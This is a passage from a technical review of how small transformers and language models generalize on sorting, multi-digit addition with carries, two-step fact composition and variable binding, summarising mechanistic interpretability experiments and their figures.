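K/N

The same method gives the chance that three gaps in a row all equal 1, which is K(K − 1)(K − 2)/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)). For N = 256:

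| Numbers in the list, K | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Three in a row equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A list of 16 numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, so single gaps of this size are common in training, although Gatmiry and colleagues describe small gaps as rare. A model that couldn't handle them would not sort its training lists perfectly. Training lists rarely contain several close numbers together, and these clusters probably cause single-stage models to fail.

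Tests on consecutive integers support this. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 256 got 89 percent of tokens right on lists of 32 consecutive numbers, while two-stage models got all of them right. If the error rate were constant across tokens, the single-stage models would sort about 3 percent of these lists without a mistake. The lists were no longer than the training lists, so length can't explain the errors. Single-stage models trained on lists of 64 numbers, which have smaller gaps between the numbers, made no mistakes on lists of 64 consecutive numbers.

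An accurate description of the failure therefore has to include spacing as well as length. Comparing lists of 16 and 32 numbers, both spaced 8 apart, could separate the two effects. If only spacing matters, the error rate per token should be the same for both lists.

Every model, including the two-stage ones, failed abruptly when the gap exceeded some size, and this size shrank as the training lists got longer. Two-stage models usually tolerated larger gaps than single-stage ones. But no two-stage model trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers generalized perfectly to the longest lists.

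### One attention stage can be enough

Further experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues show that sorting long lists does not require two attention stages. When they gave each layer two heads, every model in one setting was single-stage, and all of them generalized. One-layer models with two heads also generalized, so the failure is specific to single-stage models with one head.

Huang and colleagues found another counterexample when they translated a trained sorter into a short program. One attention step gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and a second operation keeps only the strongest candidate. If no larger number remains, attention spreads out and the second operation produces the end token. The model trained on lengths below 50 and generalized to lengths up to 150. Its procedure closely resembles the one Gatmiry and colleagues propose for single-stage models,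 so the difference may lie in how precisely a model carries it out.

Huang and colleagues' sorter also used absolute position vectors, with random offsets in training. This contradicts Gatmiry and colleagues' statement that length generalization on algorithmic tasks requires leaving out positional encoding.

Among models with four layers and one head per layer, those that needed only the first attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that needed two or more layers succeeded. A brief look inside these models didn't reveal the same clean division by gap size, so the explanation for two-layer models may not apply to them.

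### Choosing the procedure through the initial weights

Earlier sections described tasks in which the random seed determines whether a model generalizes. In sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues could control the outcome by changing the size of the initial weights in one layer. They trained 100 models per setting on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128:

| Initial scale, first layer | Initial scale, second layer | Two-stage models |
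|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They suggest that a layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and so develops useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to drive changes in the second attention layer. Whatever the reason, the 100 percent result shows that the architecture can express the solution, so the single-stage failures are failures of learning.

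Steering doesn't guarantee an equally good model. Some models with a larger second layer relied on that layer too heavily, divided the gaps less clearly and generalized less well. Researchers using this method should still test each model on crowded lists.

Whether a model is single-stage or two-stage also depends on the task and the model's size. Almost all models were single-stage when N was 64, and most were two-stage when N was 512. With N fixed at 256, widening the embedding from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the share of two-stage models from 100 percent to zero. The second layer seems to become useful when one head cannot easily distinguish the numbers.

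### Finding the minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same architecture to find the minimum of a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some models again needed the second attention layer and others didn't, but here the single-stage models generalized better. The ablation alone therefore isn't enough to identify the models that generalize better.

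The two-stage models failed when many values were close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists get longer. In a list of K numbers, the two smallest values are about N/(K + 1) apart on average, which is 241 for 16 numbers and 16 for 256. Single-stage models handled these lists better but did worse on some lists with repeated values. The researchers hypothesise that many copies of a competitor raise the required score margin by the log of their number, as in attention dilution, and that a second layer helps provide that margin. They did not analyse these models in as much detail as the sorters.

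They also tested a coin task, in which the model repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 20, it writes the remainders 8, 3, 2, 1, 0. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better to larger sets of coins. But reliance on that layer varied continuously and predicted generalization less well than in sorting. To predict which model will generalize, a researcher has to know which inputs each procedure fails on and whether those inputs become more common as length increases.

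### What carries over to other sorters

Older results fit parts of this explanation. In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of eight numbers and found that accuracy fell below 10 percent on lists of 100. The models confused close numbers, and their attention blurred after about eight output steps. Gatmiry and colleagues connect these two observations, since close numbers are more common in longer lists.

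In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023), Awasthi and Gupta trained two-layer models to sort lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100. After the second attention layer, the internal state indicated both the current number and its successor, and the last MLP removed the current number. Accuracy on lists of 100 was below 1 percent. It rose to 52.4 percent when the models were also trained to find the successor of a given number, and to 92.6 percent when the training data also included more repeated values. Without that extra task, log-length scaling of attention raised accuracy from zero to 45.2 percent.

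The lists in these tests could contain repeated values, which is a confound. On average, about 9 percent of the numbers in a list of 20 repeat an earlier one, compared with 37 percent in a list of 100. The longer lists therefore also tested whether the model could track how many copies of each number it had written.

A different training method can produce a different procedure. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one-layer transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. In accurate models, the attention scores roughly followed the order of the numbers, and about three quarters of the swaps occurred where neighbouring scores differed most. Wider embeddings made this pattern more consistent even after accuracy had stopped improving.

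Nobody has shown that large language models sort in either of the two ways found in the small transformers. A small sorter has one token and one learned vector for each number, whereas a language model may have to compare numbers that span several tokens. Language models also make errors unrelated to order. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on lists of up to 256 items. On basic lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 out of 1 for order but only 0.912 for keeping the original items. GPT-4o sorted closely spaced decimals well, so crowding was not its main difficulty.

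These models are old, but the test design is still useful. To test a current model for the small-transformer failure, a researcher can keep the list length and number of digits fixed, vary only the spacing, and score missing items separately from items in the wrong order.

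## Multi-digit addition: alignment, carries and recombination

In addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of the input. Take 3446 + 2554:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 + 2 | 4 + 5 | 4 + 5 | 6 + 4 |
| Column sum | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second number were 2553, the units column would sum to 9, no carry would start, and the answer would be 5999 instead of 6000. Language models usually write the leading digit first, so they have to resolve the whole chain of carries before writing anything. A correct procedure has four parts:

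1. Align the digits that have the same place value.
2. Add the digits in each column.
3. Work out which columns receive a carry. A column sum of 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and a sum of 8 or less never does. A sum of 9 sends one only if it receives one.
4. Combine each column's digit with its carry and write the results in order.

With random digits, a column sums to 9 with probability 1/10, so k consecutive columns all sum to 9 with probability 10^(−k). Long chains are therefore rare in random training and test data, and a model can score well without handling them.

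### A circuit that sees two columns ahead

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, described how a one-layer transformer with three heads adds five-digit numbers. To compute the thousands digit, the heads work in parallel:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries.
- Another determines whether the hundreds column sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
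- The third determines whether the tens column sums to 10 or more.

The MLP then has to map 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations to a digit. Quirke and Barez think it stores all 60 but did not test this. They did ablate each head by replacing its output with its average. On sums without carries, ablating the adding head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. This identifies the adding head, but sums without carries can't show what the other two heads contribute.

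For 3446 + 2554, this circuit would output 5000 instead of 6000. The hundreds and tens columns both sum to 9, and the carry starts in the units column, which the circuit doesn't use to compute the thousands digit. The trained model had a high loss on chains like 445 + 555 and a low one on short cases like 45 + 55. Quirke and Barez had made long chains more common in the training data, so a lack of examples probably doesn't fully explain the high loss. A second model, trained with a different seed and optimizer, had the same weakness. Checking whether the model outputs 5000 specifically would be a stronger test of the circuit.

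Other models may add differently. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* compares two small transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. One attends to the matching digits and then, when needed, to the carry, while the other spreads its attention widely.

### A failure in four stages

Shintani's tiny model has one layer, four heads and 16-dimensional vectors. Its training covered the 200 rules that turn two digits and an incoming carry into an answer digit and an outgoing carry. Its accuracy fell from 92 percent to 0.08 percent when the same sums had an extra leading zero.

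Shintani compared ways of splitting the two-digit sums into training and test sets, using a baseline that looks up the rules found in the training set. On a random 80/20 split, the baseline got every test sum right. It got none right when the test sums contained pairs of units digits, or sustained carry chains, that the training set lacked. A high score on randomly held-out sums is therefore weak evidence that a model can add. The 200 rules are enough to add numbers of any length, but only if the model can apply them in the right places.

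The first obstacle was layout. Adding the three-digit spellings to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44 percent but lowered accuracy on the original format from 92 to 59 percent. Three encodings designed around place value, digits or symmetry left exact match at 0.02 percent or less, although two of them raised per-token accuracy, given the correct prefix, from 20 percent to 33 and 36 percent. Length confounds the original model's failure, because the three-digit strings are three characters longer than any training string. The model therefore writes some answer digits using untrained position vectors.

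Shintani next tested a model that had seen both layouts on sums of three-digit numbers, and it got almost none right. In training, both addends were below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer always equalled the carry from the tens column. Copying that carry always gives the right hundreds digit in training, but it gives 0 instead of 5 for 241 + 320. The model favoured the digit this shortcut gives over the correct one.

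Extra training examples aimed at the confusion reversed that preference. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share with both top digits right rose from 0.02 to 69 percent. A control model trained on the same amount of extra data, all duplicates of familiar sums, kept the wrong preference. But exact match in the repaired model rose only to 3.3 percent, because it now combined the right upper digits with wrong lower ones.

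To find out what would fix this, Shintani started from a model with the carry repair and added equal amounts of four kinds of data. These are the exact-match percentages on three-digit sums:

| Added data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Upper digits only | 32.6 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Lower digits only | 39.6 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
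| Lower digits with the right upper digits | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |

The model benefited most from examples that trained it on the lower and upper digits together. So did a two-layer model with vectors twice as wide, in all five seeds. However, even the control scored about ten times the 3.3 percent reached after the carry repair, so other changes to the training must also have helped.

In the larger model, 95 to 97 percent of the remaining errors with correct top digits affected only the tens digit. This digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Data targeting the direction of this error raised exact match on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4 to 82.2 percent, averaged over ten seeds, and beat the control in nine of them.

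The controls show that the amount of extra training doesn't explain these gains. They are less conclusive for the carry repair, because the control data repeated familiar sums while the targeted examples were new. Each repair also produced a new model, so the order of the stages may depend on the order of the repairs. The experiments show that one accuracy figure can hide several failures and that a model can fail after seeing every rule it needs, but they can't show that larger models fail in the same order.

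Shintani bases the carry explanation on outputs, logits and attention summaries, and does not reconstruct the full circuit. A more direct test would swap the internal states that hold the tens carry in two sums and check whether the hundreds digits change accordingly.

### Separate neurons for separate digits

Larger language models also appear to compute digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. They then swapped these neurons' activations between sums. For example, a model answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. Moving the units neurons' activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 573.

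For addition in Llama 3 8B, the swaps worked 51 percent of the time in the units column, 33 percent in the tens and 68.5 percent in the hundreds. In the 70B model, they worked 24, 15 and 33.5 percent of the time. The swaps mostly changed only the intended digit, which is good evidence that the columns are partly independent. But the circuits are large, with an average of 60 percent of each layer's MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B belonging to at least one of the groups.

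The main tests used sums without carries. In another, Baeumel and colleagues moved the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, the answer with the carry included. The model therefore seems to handle carries elsewhere.

### How far ahead language models look

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models check only the next column for a carry and guess if it sums to 9. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on three-digit sums. These are the percentages of correct hundreds digits:

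| Tens column | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums to 8 or less | 100 | 99–100 |
| Sums to 10 or more | 100 | 99 |
| Sums to 9 and receives a carry | 77 | 81 |
| Sums to 9 and receives no carry | 71 | 86 |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts. While the models were generating the hundreds digit, probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24 percent of the time, which also suggests that the models mostly ignore the units column.

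A model that guessed would get only 50 percent right in the last two rows. With random digits, 10 percent of columns sum to 9, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of 95 percent. The paper predicts 97.4 percent, close to what it measured, because it treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Three of the four measured accuracies were higher than 95 percent, between 97.1 and 98.0 percent, so the models seem to get some information from beyond the next column.

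Llama-3-8B writes three digits as one token and got nearly all of these sums right. Its accuracy dropped on six-digit sums when a carry had to pass through the column just after the first token. The model can apparently resolve a chain of carries within a token, but not reliably beyond it.

Adding more numbers makes carries harder to predict. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous. The hypothesis predicts 88 percent accuracy on the leading digit. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 91 percent and Mistral 81 percent.

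Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest that the limit is gradual. In their account, a model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the thousands column of 3446 + 2554, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1. For 3446 + 2553 it is 0.999, so a tiny error in the estimate can change the carry.

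When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 explained 80 percent of the variation in the error rate. With that much noise, a model would get the carry wrong about 2 percent of the time at Φ = 0.90 and 42 percent at Φ = 0.99. A strict one-column lookahead can't distinguish these cases, because the next column sums to 9 in both. The same noise would give roughly 70 to 75 percent accuracy on the hard rows of the table above. This is closer to Mistral's scores than guessing would be, although the noise estimate comes from Qwen3-4B.

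Wen and colleagues also used probes to decode a column sum and a carry from the last layer, then recomputed each digit from the two, getting 86.7 percent of digits correct. Using the true column sum raised accuracy to 90.5 percent, while using the true carry instead raised it to 96.0 percent, so the carry is the less reliable of the two. They also showed that shifting the last layer's state towards that of a higher digit changes the answer, more easily when the state is near a boundary between digits. This intervention is weaker evidence about carries, because the last layer feeds directly into the output.

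In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), Dalton studied versions of Olmo-3-7B that wrote out their working. Probes could read the carries, but changing them inside the model rarely changed the answer as expected. Dalton used 64 pairs of sums in which switching one carry should change only one answer digit. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6 percent of cases in one version and 12.5 percent in another. Direct activation patching never produced it. The model may spread the carry over many activations, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place. Even success on these pairs would not have been enough to establish that the model uses a carry variable, since a proposed variable can pass on matched pairs and fail on randomly chosen sums.

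Part of the difficulty comes from writing the leading digit first. *The Confidence Shortcut (2026)* studies masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. A probe selected digits whose incoming carry the model could already determine from the neighbouring column. Filling in those digits first raised the number of correct sums from 141 to 180 out of 180 in one model and from 165 to 179 in another, but lowered accuracy in two other models.

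### Addition errors in frontier models

In February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues, in *AI-rithmetic*, gave commercial models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for most of the wrong answers:

- **Misalignment:** at least the first six digits match the result of adding the numbers with one of them shifted by up to ten places.
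- **Borderline carry:** the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right totals 9, or one too low when that column totals 10. The total includes any incoming carry.

| Model | Wrong answers explained by the two kinds | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

A random answer would count as misaligned only about 0.002 percent of the time, so coincidence can't explain these errors. Tokenization may contribute. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to split numbers in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. Gemini models, which appear to use one token per digit,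 most often shifted a number by one place. But models with one token per digit tended to make more alignment errors overall, so larger tokens may help when the groups are complete.

Borderline carries behaved differently. Bie and colleagues assume that a model gets each one wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, so it gets all n right with probability

(1 − p)^n

This is the constant-error model q^L applied only to the difficult columns. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If p is 1 percent, the transformer avoids a carry error in 86 percent of such sums. The researchers tested the constant-error assumption on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries by recording where the first carry error fell. The fit was closest for Gemma 3 27B, while several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last borderline carry.

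The noise explanation also fits these errors, but Bie and colleagues looked only at outputs. Their figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, and later models would need a new test.

### Telling the model which digits belong together

Research in 2024 made large gains on alignment by building place value into the positional encoding. Position coupling, also called Abacus, gives the same position number to digits with the same place value. In 3446 + 2554 = 6000, the units digits 6, 4 and 0 share a number. An attention head can then find the digits to add by matching position numbers, whatever the length of the sum. Training adds a random offset to these numbers.

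Relative positions can do a similar job if padding gives every number the same width, because matching digits are then always the same distance apart. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, trained such a model on numbers of up to five digits. Its accuracy declined gradually as the numbers grew, but it generalized to nearly 50 digits, while a model with absolute positions failed at six. At 50 digits, the numbers filled the whole width and accuracy dropped abruptly, apparently because the model had come to rely on the padding between numbers in every training example.

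Adding zeros to the end of both numbers moves the other digits to higher places, but this was not enough to teach addition to a model with absolute positions. On ten-digit sums, most errors were in the units digit, probably because the units digits had always been zero when the higher places were in use.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) trained models to sum many numbers using a scratchpad, where the model writes a running total after each number. Every digit gets two position IDs, one for its place value and one for the number it belongs to. After training on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, the median model got at least 90 percent of sums right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. With the same scratchpad, models using NoPE or FIRE, another positional encoding, failed completely on 13 numbers of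 13 digits.

Shintani's simplified version of coupling did not improve exact match on the new layout. The difference from Cho and colleagues' result may come from the training data, since they varied both the length of the numbers and how many there were, while Shintani's model was trained on one length. The model's small size may also have mattered.

Even with better alignment, a model still has to handle carries. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute the gradual decline in their model's accuracy to harder carry chains, and found that including more of these chains in the short training sums improved accuracy on long sums. Random test sums contain few long carry chains. Only about one 50-digit sum in 2,000 has five consecutive columns that each add to 9, so a model with a short lookahead could still get almost all random 50-digit sums right.

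### A written circuit with a known limit

In *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026), Rivadeneira Quintero had an AI agent write addition circuits directly into two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The agent added attention heads and MLP neurons to existing layers without fitting any weights to the answers of example sums. It could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. All ten finished versions, five per model, got every answer right in tests of 100 random sums at each length up to 30 digits.

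Rivadeneira Quintero also fine-tuned the larger model on sums of up to 12 digits with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. The model scored 91.5 percent on lengths 1 to 12, 13.0 percent on lengths 13 to 20, and zero on lengths 21 to 30. This training therefore did not produce a procedure that a slightly enlarged version of the same network can express.

According to the agent's own reports, the written circuits can fail when several columns in a row each sum to 9, with the number needed ranging from 5 to 8 depending on the version. A test of 3,000 random sums, spread evenly over lengths 1 to 30, contains on average about 0.35 runs of five such columns. The perfect scores are therefore almost no evidence that the circuits handle these runs, and testing for the failure requires sums built to contain them.

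## New combinations of known parts: two-step inference and variable binding

In a carry chain, the result for one column is an input to the next. A question that combines two facts has the same structure but only two steps, and models can fail at it even when they recall each fact correctly on its own. Suppose a model has learned that Ana's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cairo. It may complete "Ana's mother was born in" with the wrong city, but name Cairo if it first writes "Ana's mother is Beth".

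### Where the model stores the second fact

A model that answers immediately has to look up both facts in a single pass through its layers. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) traced the failure to where the model stores those facts. Lower layers use "Ana" and "mother" to look up Beth, the bridge entity that links the two facts. Later layers must then look up Beth's birthplace. But the model learned that fact from text containing the word "Beth", so the lower layers could do the lookup. Training favors storing a second copy in later layers only if the fact also occurs as the second step of a combined question. Writing out the first step avoids the problem, because "Beth" then enters the model as a new token and passes through the lower layers.

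Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 fictional facts about 2,000 entities. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus combined questions built from 95 percent of the facts. After about 14,000 steps, the model fitted this data but got at most 9.2 percent of new combinations of the same facts right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The other 5 percent of facts never appeared in a combined training question, and accuracy on questions that combined them was still zero after 2 million steps.

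Using the logit lens and activation patching, the researchers located the boundary between the two lookups at layer 5. The bridge entity's state there had little effect on the answer at first and much more after grokking, which suggests that the model began by memorizing whole questions. With 7.2 combined questions for each usable fact, memorizing requires the model to store about 314,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each of the 40,000 facts. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, favours the two-step circuit because it stores less.

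When the model failed on facts that had never occurred in a combination, layer 5 still held the right bridge entity. The first lookup had worked, so Wang and colleagues inferred that the second fact was missing from the upper layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this inference in a similar model. Accuracy eventually rose on questions whose first fact had never occurred in a combination, but it stayed near chance whenever the second fact had never occurred in one.

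They then trained only the upper layers further on the neglected facts, using internal states instead of tokens as input and no combined questions. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially, which is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked the facts in a usable form.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, suggest a slightly different cause, which is that the model retrieves the bridge entity too late for a second lookup. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity became readable around layer 5 for familiar combinations, but only from layer 7 for facts that had never been used in a combination. Late retrieval may contribute to failures when both facts are new to combinations, but it can't explain why Zhang and colleagues' model failed when only the second fact was new to them.

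### Two lookups at the same time

The same architecture can combine facts that it never combined in training if neither lookup depends on the other. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare two entities, for example to decide whether Ana is older than Carl. Some facts again occurred only on their own in training. After extended training, the model correctly compared entities whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

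In this circuit, the lower layers look up both ages in parallel, each at its own entity's position, and the upper layers compare the results. The model needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, where it learned all of them. The failure on birthplaces therefore doesn't come from a general inability to use facts in new combinations.

### Two-step questions in language models

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a related pattern in larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on fictional facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two fictional facts but could combine a fictional fact with a real one. Pretraining may have made the real fact available to later layers by including it in many combinations, but the experiment doesn't test this.

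Models do better when both facts are real. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced both. The scores don't show whether the models use the circuit found in small transformers.

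A model can fail at two-step inference even when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tests this with prompts in which three statements give people's birth years and three more link other people to those years, as in "Carl was born in the same year as Ana". Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Facts missing from the upper layers can't explain this, because the model reads the facts from the prompt. These were base models, without the later training that commercial models receive.

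### Reusing the same layers

If the problem is that later layers lack the second fact, sharing weights between layers should fix it. A looped transformer passes its input through the same block of layers several times. On the second pass, the layers that store Beth's birthplace receive Beth as part of their input.

Kohli and colleagues tested this on the same kind of data by looping a block of four layers. With one pass through the block, the model failed on every question about facts that were never combined in training, but with two passes it learned to combine them. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as two passes, stayed at zero. The looped model first memorized the training questions, then handled new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training, and only much later combined facts that had appeared in none.

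Zhang and colleagues also looped four layers twice, using both artificial symbols and natural-language questions built from Wikidata. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and data | Only the second fact is new to combinations | Both facts are new to combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, natural language | 79 | 66 |
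| Llama-style, natural language | 74 | 62 |

Looping also made the bridge entity's internal state resemble the state produced by its own token, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one. The repair is only partial in most rows of the table. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also cautions that models with shared layers may transfer to new facts less well than expected.

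### How far looping reaches

Looped models can also follow longer chains than those in training, up to a point. Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 12 facts. The models struggled on longer chains when run for the same number of passes as in training, but extra passes at test time let a model trained with six passes reach 14 facts and one trained with eight reach 19. The best model with a fixed number of training passes learned chains of up to 16 facts and reached 24. Too many passes made results worse, because the right answer's lead over its closest competitor peaked and then shrank.

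Liang and colleagues examined the internals of two looped designs trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens. Each input is a starting entity followed by relations to apply in order. One design keeps the current entity at a fixed marker and selects the next relation on each pass. The other moves the result along the sequence, so each relation's position comes to hold the entity reached so far.

In the fixed-marker design, per-step accuracy at relations 12 to 19 averaged 5.5 percent when the input had 30 tokens. Replacing the marker's state with the one from a 20-token input that was identical up to that point raised accuracy to 83.6 percent. The swap left the relation tokens unchanged, so the longer input had damaged the running state. Attention dilution may be responsible, but the swap doesn't test for it.

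The moving design has a different weakness. An entity that had gone through extra passes was still readable 96.9 percent of the time, but its score for producing the right next entity had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a direction estimated from the difference between fresh and old states raised the score to 0.698. Counting studies had raised the possibility that a probe can read a value the model can't use. This intervention directly changed whether the model could use the value, while the value remained readable.

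Models can also succeed on long chains by using a shortcut. In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' data, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to handle chains of 80. Patching showed that their answers depended almost entirely on the last few relations. A relation in that data could map several entities to the same one, so chains with different starting points could reach the same entity, and after enough steps the starting point hardly mattered. The researchers removed the shortcut by making every relation one-to-one, and the limits of 14 to 24 facts come from that version.

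Liang and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1, modulo 50, turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so a model doesn't need to distinguish them to get the right result. On such tasks, models often answered long inputs correctly even though many intermediate values were hard to read from their states.

### A circuit that applies new rules from the prompt

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a small transformer that does generalize to new combinations. Each prompt defines its own symbols. For example, it might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and translate "B S D" as "pink blue pink". The model then has to translate "A S B". The function S outputs the colors of the phrase's third, first and third symbols, in that order, so the answer is "blue red blue".

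The model has two encoder layers, which read the prompt, and two decoder layers, which write the answer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it got 94 percent of new ones right. It works in three steps:

1. In the definition of S, attention heads link each colour to its symbol's place. "Pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third".
2. In the question, A is first and B is third. Other heads attach these places to red and blue.
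3. The decoder reads the pattern from the definition and, for each place, outputs the colour now attached to it.

The model therefore needs no stored meaning for S, and probes for the function's identity performed at chance. Ablations support the first step, in which two encoder heads supply the positions in the definition. Removing either head disrupted this information later in the model, while keeping only these two encoder heads preserved it.

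Tang and colleagues then swapped the places attached to A and B inside the model. The main output head moved its attention to the other colour, as predicted, but accuracy fell only to 76 percent. Randomly shuffling the places had no systematic effect. Backup heads probably kept accuracy from falling further, since removing any single head barely affected performance. The researchers analysed only attention heads, so the MLPs may also play a part. They found a similar circuit in a second model with more layers and fewer heads.

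The circuit depends heavily on symbol order. When the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, even though the symbols and the length were unchanged. In training, the function had always been the second symbol.

### Binding items by position

Tang and colleagues' circuit tracks positions because the task is about order. A model can also use position as a shortcut when it only has to remember which items belong together, a problem known as binding. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave a 12-layer transformer a list such as "red circle, green triangle", then a second list that assigned a label to each shape. Given a colour, the model had to return the label of the shape with that colour. Its accuracy was perfect with up to eight shapes, the most it saw in training, but averaged 37.2 percent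 with more.

The model had learned to match list positions. It found separately that red and the circle were in the first pair, then returned the circle's label without storing "red circle" as a unit. To establish this, the researchers built pairs of inputs on which matching by position and matching by content give different answers, then moved activations from one input to the other. Probe results supported this, since the colour was hard to read at the shape's position.

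Buzeta and colleagues next trained the same model on pictures of the shapes, then on a mixture of pictures and text, still with at most eight shapes. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent, and the model now matched mainly by content. They suggest that pictures discourage the shortcut because a shape can appear anywhere in an image, so its location gives no information about the label.

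Pictures also fill many more token positions than short text lists, which could explain the gain by itself. As a control, the researchers spread the text out with noise tokens that the model could not attend to:

| Training | Accuracy with more than eight shapes |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% |
| Pictures and text | 69.5% |
| Pictures and text, with noise tokens | 83.6% |

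Unfamiliar positions therefore account for part of the failure, and pictures help with more than that part. The model trained on text with noise still matched mainly by position.

Released models show a weaker version of the same shift. Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, scored 76.0 percent on a text-only retrieval test, and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6 percent. The ratio of content matching to position matching was 2.46 in the Qwen 3 vision model and 1.82 in the text-only model, but in the two earlier generations the ratio differed little between vision and text-only models. The text-only models already relied more on content than on position, and comparing released models can't separate the effect of images from other differences in training.

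### Initial weights that favour composing or memorizing

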